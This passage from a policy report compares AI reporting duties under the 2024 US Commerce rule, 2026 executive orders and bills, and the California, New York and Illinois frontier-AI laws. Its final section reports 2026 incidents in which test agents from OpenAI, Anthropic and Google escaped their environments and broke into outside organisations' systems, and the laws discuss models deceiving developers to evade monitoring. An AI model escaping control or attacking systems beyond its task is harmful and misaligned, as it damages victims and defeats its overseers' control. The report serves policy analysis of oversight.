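The rule would have set a timetable for the reporting that the order required in general terms. It would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS if they were carrying out an AI training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. They would also have had to report acquiring, developing or coming to possess a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. BIS raised the network speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

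The training run triggered the reporting requirement, whether or not the developer put the model on the market. Developers would have had to report a model they kept for internal use, even one used only to help train its successor. This is the most important difference from the EU rule, and on this point the American rule is better.

Companies had to email notices four times a year, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, listing the activities they planned for the following six months. The notice could be brief. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order, and could add others. The company had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

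A company that starts a 90-day run above the threshold on 1 August would notify BIS 108 days ahead if it had already planned the run by 15 April, and BIS could have detailed answers by late May. If the company decided on the run only on 20 July, its next notice would be due on 15 October, day 76 of training, and the answers would arrive after the run had finished. Under the EU's two-week deadline, a company that made the same late decision would have to notify the Commission by 3 August. Few companies could arrange a run of that size in under two weeks, so the quarterly timetable would usually have given earlier warning than in the 20 July case.

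After notifying BIS of a run or a cluster, a company had to file each quarter for seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing further to report. BIS would therefore have noticed if a company stopped reporting. It could still have missed a company that never reported, because the rule contained no routine inspections, although the Act does allow the government to inspect premises and records and to take sworn testimony.

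BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat all of it as confidential. Section 705 forbids publication unless the president determines that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defence. The rule therefore had no equivalent of the EU's public list of models.

The reporting burden was small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that new respondents would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. It also acknowledged that the order's lowest compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so in September 2024 the rule mostly concerned models that companies had not yet trained.

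### What Commerce had learned before the revocation

Commerce sought reports before the rule was in place. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The proposed rule refers to companies that had completed the survey and exempts them from repeating information they had already given, so BIS received at least some of the reports.

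Very little else is public. The answers were confidential, and the proposed rule does not name the respondents or give their number. Since almost no existing model exceeded 10^26 operations, the answers probably dealt more with plans, security measures and clusters than with finished models. The survey also had an obvious gap because BIS had to work out for itself whom to ask.

The comment period on the rule closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the change of president, and Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule in that time. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, once the agency's page about the order, now contains little more than a notice that the order was rescinded on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14148 rescinded it, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the US Code.

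A further order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required the president's advisers to review every action taken under Order 14110 and identify those that might obstruct American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they had done so. So even a final rule might have had little effect after January 2025, although Commerce would have needed longer to remove it.

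### The voluntary order of June 2026

The Trump administration came back to the subject because of cyberattacks. Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Participating developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, selected organisations with early access. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But under the final text, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

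Order 14110 gave officials documents about training, starting before the training began, while Order 14409 can give them the model itself, but only when it is nearly ready for release. Under Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are covered using a classified test of their cyber abilities, and compute plays no part. A developer cannot tell from its own records whether its model is covered, and if it never asks, it has no official reason to think that it is.

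How voluntary the framework is remains disputed. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points to the procedures that the order sets up, including classified tests and a government-run review period. Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) still listed whether the framework was truly voluntary as an open question in late July, when it was nearly finished. Companies had reason to wonder, because in June government action had taken two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

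*We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes the administration for imposing export controls on a leading developer with little or no justification, probably referring to the same episode. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably do this again to a company that did not "cooperate". That may well lead developers to volunteer their models.

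The administration has since added more voluntary commitments. In September, six technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a lighter approach than the June order. In October, Jay Clayton, the head of the new task force, said the task force was considering mandatory reporting for AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

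### Bills that would restore a federal duty

Members of Congress introduced or drafted several bills in the second half of 2026 that would make some form of reporting compulsory. The bills respond mainly to that summer's break-ins by AI agents, and most concern incidents or releases. The FRONTIER Act has been before the House since members of both parties introduced it on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, notes that the bill shortened the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, from 15 days in an earlier draft, and would create a public federal registry of large frontier developers.

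The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the June framework compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

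Three other proposals differ in who must report and who can stop a model. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) covers a bill on emergency shutdowns. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, which both appeared in early December.

| Proposal | Event that creates the duty | What the government would get | Power over the model |
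|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | A critical safety incident | A report within 72 hours | Commerce could suspend development, release or internal use in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident with a system offered to others | A report to Homeland Security within 15 days | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown |
| American AI Security Act | First release or substantial modification | NSA access to the model, with training and test information | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations |
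| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external deployment | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Commerce could block release |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Evaluation through independent organisations | Release needs approval |

None of these accounts mentions a notice of a planned training run or a register of computing clusters, the two things Order 14110 collected. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would cover models used internally and let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve. The Kill Switch Act is the weakest on this point, because it covers only systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would apparently have missed the July breach that prompted it, which began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Rep. Whitesides's office has announced a narrower bill that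 would have the same testing centre monitor how much AI systems develop their own successors.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to publish reports on new models and report major safety incidents to Commerce. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model.

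The bills face a slow Congress and a hostile president. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September 2026 eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and supporters will then have to reintroduce whatever has not passed. Some Republicans might help, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If the act passed in spring 2027, those measures would take effect in autumn 2028.

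### The weakness of executive action

BIS sent out its survey 88 days after Biden signed the order. Three years later, Congress had still not passed a comparable reporting requirement. An order that draws on an existing statute is a reasonable way to start if the aim is to find out quickly what a handful of companies are doing.

A reporting duty created by executive order lasts only until a president revokes it. Order 14110 was in force for 448 days, and BIS took more than ten months of that time to produce a proposal. Secrecy may have made the reports easier to abolish, since nobody outside the government had seen one and could say what the country was losing. Publishing even the number of reports might have helped. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a president could use the same section to survey AI developers again, but would face the same argument over its limits.

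Developers have little security under executive action either. The clause against mandatory licensing in the June 2026 order limits only how officials may interpret that section. It does not bind later orders or prevent the government from using export controls against a company that declines to take part. The Cato Institute objects that no specific statute limits such sanctions and that the executive need not publish its reasons for them. A statute could fix the threshold, deadline and penalty for both sides, and repealing it would take another vote in Congress. At the end of 2026, only states have such laws for frontier developers, and California's was the first.

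## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires AI developers to publish documents about how they manage the most serious risks, and to send the state confidential reports on accidents and on models they use internally. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of its definitions. All three laws use the same threshold as Order 14110, 10^26 training operations, but attach different duties to it.

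### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Foundation models learn from broad data, produce general output and can adapt to many kinds of task, so the term is close to the EU's general-purpose model. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change. The law gives no method for estimating compute and no margin of error.

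A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. In the examples from the discussion of the EU rule, the owner of the 100,000-chip run would become a frontier developer on the first day of training, because the owner intends to pass 10^26 operations. The 20,000-chip run would never make its owner a frontier developer.

Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold very little would fall below that threshold, unless a company with enough revenue controlled it. Such laboratories are also the most likely to keep a model unreleased.

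Much of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
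- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activities and risks from information that is already public in much the same form. The harm must come from a single incident, so many separate small frauds would fall outside the definition, however large their total.

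### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and comply with it. The developer must explain in the framework how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk and when it uses outside assessors. It must also explain how it guards unreleased model weights, identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and manages the risks of internal use. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

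The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, so a company can comply by writing a lax framework and following it. Falling short of a demanding framework can bring a penalty, which gives developers some reason to promise little, though anyone can read a developer's framework and compare it with a competitor's.

The second public document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer has to give only basic facts:

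- its website and a way to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages and types of output the model supports;
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information meets this requirement.

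SB 53 closes part of the gap left by voluntary publication. If training GPT-4.1 took more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI's judgement that it was not a frontier model would not matter under the law. Google's document on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been late if that model's training passed the same threshold. Large developers still have some discretion over updates, because each explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

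Developers can redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A restricted release to business partners, like that of Claude Mythos, therefore seems to require a report unless the partners received the model mainly to test it. A model that never leaves the company doesn't require a report.

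### What developers send to the state in confidence

Two kinds of report go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes, fires and other disasters. The first is a summary that a large frontier developer must send of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the company informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

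The law does not specify what the summary must contain, so a company need not give the model's name or training compute. The duty also depends on the company having made an assessment. The company can't decline to make any, because its framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use and it must comply with that framework. But it largely decides how often to make assessments and for which models.

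The other kind of report covers critical safety incidents. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must file one within 15 days of discovering an incident. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, and must still report it to the Office of Emergency Services within the 15 days.

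Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs them to the same portal as developers. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a yearly review | Anyone |
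| Transparency report, basic facts | All frontier developers | By the time of deployment | Anyone |
| Transparency report, risk summaries | Large frontier developers | By the time of deployment | Anyone |
| Summary of internal-use assessments | Large frontier developers | Normally every three months | State officials with a need to know |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | State officials, and others to whom they pass it |

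Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, which normally lets people request government documents. The office or the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because only a handful of developers are above the threshold, officials may find it hard to give much detail without revealing which company was involved.

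### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The law defines a critical safety incident as any of the following.

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them out of the company, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
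4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require actual harm. If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt, the developer has no duty to report the theft, although the thieves can now run the model without its safeguards. If an AI agent escapes its test environment and does $30 million of damage to another company's computers, but injures nobody, the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. On the natural reading of the definition, that event counts only if the agent also deceived its own developer in the way the fourth category describes. The AI agent break-ins of 2026 tested these categories.

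Only the fourth category can produce a warning before somebody is hurt. It is also the hardest to apply, because the company itself has to decide whether a model's behaviour was deceptive and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Engineers could disagree in good faith about the same logs, and a company that would rather not report could conclude that the model was merely confused.

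### False statements and whistleblowers

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

This rule is broader than the reporting duties because it also covers voluntary announcements. If a company's tests showed that a model could help somebody make a nerve agent, and its launch post said the model could not, the post would break the law even though the company didn't have to publish it. The rule doesn't stop developers from advertising benchmark scores, which are claims about ability and mostly have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. It also doesn't require a company to make any statement.

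People inside the company are the most likely to know that such a statement is false or that a report is missing. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent them from disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

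Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, excluding any who are accused. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. This chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly, including a theft of weights that causes only property damage, but the difference affects which employees are protected, not what the company must report.

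### What the state can do about a missing report

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own framework. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so because its penalties section covers only large frontier developers.

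A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU could fine a company of about that size up to 3 per cent, several hundred times as much. A suit would also bring bad publicity, which may worry a big developer more than the fine.

SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer, demand its documents or test its models. The office relies on what the developer sends and on tips from employees and the public. The law asks the state's Department of Technology to recommend improvements to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. Considering outside verification is sensible because outsiders cannot currently check the compute total on which the law depends with any ease.

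### No notice of a training run

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but it does not have to tell anyone that it has started.

Suppose a large developer begins the 90-day run with 100,000 chips on 1 August, having planned it since early spring. Under the rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, it would have had to notify the department by 15 April. In the EU, if it intended to sell the model there and estimated the compute 60 days before the run, it would have to notify the Commission by 16 June. In California, it would not have to report anything when it planned the run, when the run passed 10^26 operations on 29 August, or when training ended in late October.

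If the company then used the model internally and assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so, it would send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the assessment, normally within three months. The public would learn of the model when the company released it, or from a rumour. So SB 53 gives officials later notice than the EU rule does when a developer plans to put its model on the European market. If the developer keeps the model in-house, California may learn more than the Commission, because SB 53 expressly covers internal use.

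### What legislators cut

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate advanced AI. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the final votes. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 per cent for repeat offences.

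SB 1047 would also have required operators of computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. This would have been a form of independent detection. Order 14110 planned a similar duty for cloud providers, but only for foreign customers. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, writing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a working group led by academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for recommendations. Its June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The report compared AI developers with the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes cancer and hid it.

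Wiener drafted SB 53 to follow the report, and legislators then narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. The committee's analysis, prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes. These affect reporting most:

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Internal-use risk assessments | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
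| Critical safety incidents | Some categories without actual harm | Actual harm required in three of four categories |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue line for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General could change the definition of a covered developer | Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature |
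| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

The removal of contractors matters because developers often hire outside specialists to attack their models or audit their work. The committee pointed out that these people lost their protection.

The change to incident reporting most affects what the state can learn. Industries such as aviation collect reports of near misses because these are much more common than crashes and show where the next crash may come from. Under the final text of SB 53, a developer must report a theft of weights or a loss of control only after somebody has been hurt. The law encourages companies to report incidents with models below the threshold, but has no similar provision for near misses.

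### The arguments over the bill

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. It argued in a letter to the committee that the bill would write into law what it and other leading companies already did, and that without the bill they might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Wan and colleagues measured a fall in transparency scores in 2025, which is consistent with that concern. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because a company that already publishes long system cards has to change less to comply with a law requiring them than its less forthcoming competitors do.

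The letter praised the principle of "trust but verify", which the working group had endorsed, but by then the bill no longer required audits. It relied largely on trust in developers, backed by whistleblowers and a ban on lying.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They said it should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The objection is partly right. A frontier developer with little revenue still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it faces no fine and does not have to report on internal use. The law does not apply at all to firms that train capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations.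 The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

The same groups objected to sending the state summaries of internal risk assessments every three months. They called the frequency unnecessary and feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal the files. The second concern is reasonable, since an emergency-management office may not be well equipped to protect secrets from foreign intelligence services. SB 53 limits access to staff with a specific need to know and requires only summaries, which reduces both what a thief could gain and what officials could learn.

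They also considered $1 million excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They said a company might not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. These points seem weaker. The penalty depends on severity and only the Attorney General can seek it, so a developer is unlikely to face the maximum for an honest mistake. A first report needs only a few facts, and the developer can amend it.

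The groups also complained that the bill ignored companies that adapt another developer's model. They wanted it to state that the original developer has no responsibility once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified the model. The final law includes no such provision, and it has nothing like the EU's rough rule that responsibility passes to a company that uses more than a third of the original compute to modify a model.

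### New York: registration and a 72-hour deadline

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The original version was stricter than SB 53. According to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, it would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model. The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

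Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced nearly all of its text with language modelled on California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

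Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports as identical in the two states. The wording differs slightly, since New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law uses "approaches". Both states define a critical safety incident the same way, so New York has the same gap for incidents without injuries.

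Incident reports are due much sooner in New York than in California. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the final act, gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition is probably more important than the shorter period. If engineers found alarming logs on 1 March and the company finished its investigation on 20 March, the report would be due in New York by 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, and report on 4 April.

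To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, large frontier developers must also register with a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change. This resembles a licence, but the act does not let officials refuse a statement that meets the requirements.

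Developers register as companies and don't have to list their training runs or say how many frontier models they have. New York will know which companies to ask for information, whereas the Commerce Department had to identify them itself in 2024. The state must also publish the list of companies that have filed. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, about $365,000 a year, on top of the act's other penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

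In New York, the recipient is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original bill would have let the Attorney General read companies' safety protocols without redactions. The final act gives the new office no such right, but the office can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's list of example requirements is open-ended, so the office could perhaps ask for notice of planned training runs without a new law. A developer would probably argue in court that such a rule went beyond what the legislature intended.

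New York has also put money into checking what developers write. In November 2026 the trade news site The Paypers reported that the registration portal had opened for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. At the same time, the governor launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the new office review companies' safety frameworks. The act does not require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, so its evaluations may be limited to models on the market and whatever companies agree to share.

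On one subject New York has less than California. The final act has no section protecting whistleblowers, although the original one did.

### Illinois: outside audits

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Edly-Allen, said the aim was to have safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Most of the law follows California's and New York's, including the definitions, the 72-hour deadline and the registration of large developers.

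Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes this as a move from transparency to verification. California's legislators had planned a similar requirement for 2030 but dropped it.

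Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or copies.

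The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

The audit should help find some missing reports. An auditor with access to internal files could notice that a company had assessed the risks of an unreleased model but never sent the state a summary. The auditor can also compare the framework with what engineers do, which no outsider can do under the other two laws.

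The audit requirement has several limits, however. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a motive to be lenient. The auditor still judges the company against the company's own framework. Officials have a right to see only the redacted report, so an auditor may know of a serious failing whose full details the state has no right to see.

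The audit also covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a separate section, so an auditor would examine it only indirectly, by checking whether the company followed its framework's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents. The omission is odd because an unreported incident is the violation outsiders are least able to find.

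### How the three laws fit together

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
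| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Notice of a planned training run | None | None | None |

Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states and nationwide. The second view seems more accurate for now. A company that writes one framework and one transparency report, and reports every incident within 72 hours, will meet most of the requirements of all three. The remaining work is two registrations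 and the Illinois audit.

Each state also lets a federal rule replace parts of its own law. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows it counts as complying with the state's incident rules, even if it reports only to the federal government. New York would accept the same arrangement for incidents but would require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also included independent audits.

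## AI agent break-ins of 2026: what companies disclosed, when and to whom

In July 2026, about half a year after California's SB 53 took effect, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, announced that somebody had broken into its systems. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta also came to light that year, along with another at OpenAI. SB 53 probably did not require developers to report most of these incidents, so they show how developers disclose failures when the choice is largely their own.

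### When each company learned and when the news came out

According to City & State PA (2026), OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model when its agents escaped. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

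OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website on 18 June, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this on 10 September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests since April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September, after press reports, Google confirmed an incident during a test in May.

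| Case | Event | Developer learned | Disclosure | Who disclosed it first | Days from start of event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 5 (10 for OpenAI's own announcement) |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | Not established | 10 September, to the Australian government | Apparently OpenAI | 84 |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Not established | 30 July | Anthropic | 91 to 120 for the earliest event |
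| Google | May | Not established | September | The press | 93 to 152 |
| Meta | August | Not established | Not established | Not established | Cannot be calculated |

The ranges allow for the fact that only the month is known. For Meta's August incident, too few dates are firm for any calculation.

The fastest disclosure came from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, with which the state later sued the company. Hugging Face had detected the attack independently, which no regulator had done. In the Australian case, the victim apparently noticed nothing, and twelve weeks passed before the break-in was disclosed.

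OpenAI deserves some credit for going public within a day of reaching its conclusion. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its part in it quiet. OpenAI's announcement also read a little like a product launch, because it advertised the strength of the company's model while admitting a failure. It called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", a phrase quoted in Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

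Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that companies will volunteer bad news, since no victim or reporter seems to have forced it. It came at least three months after the earliest event and nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which may have prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. But Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

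### Whether SB 53 required a report

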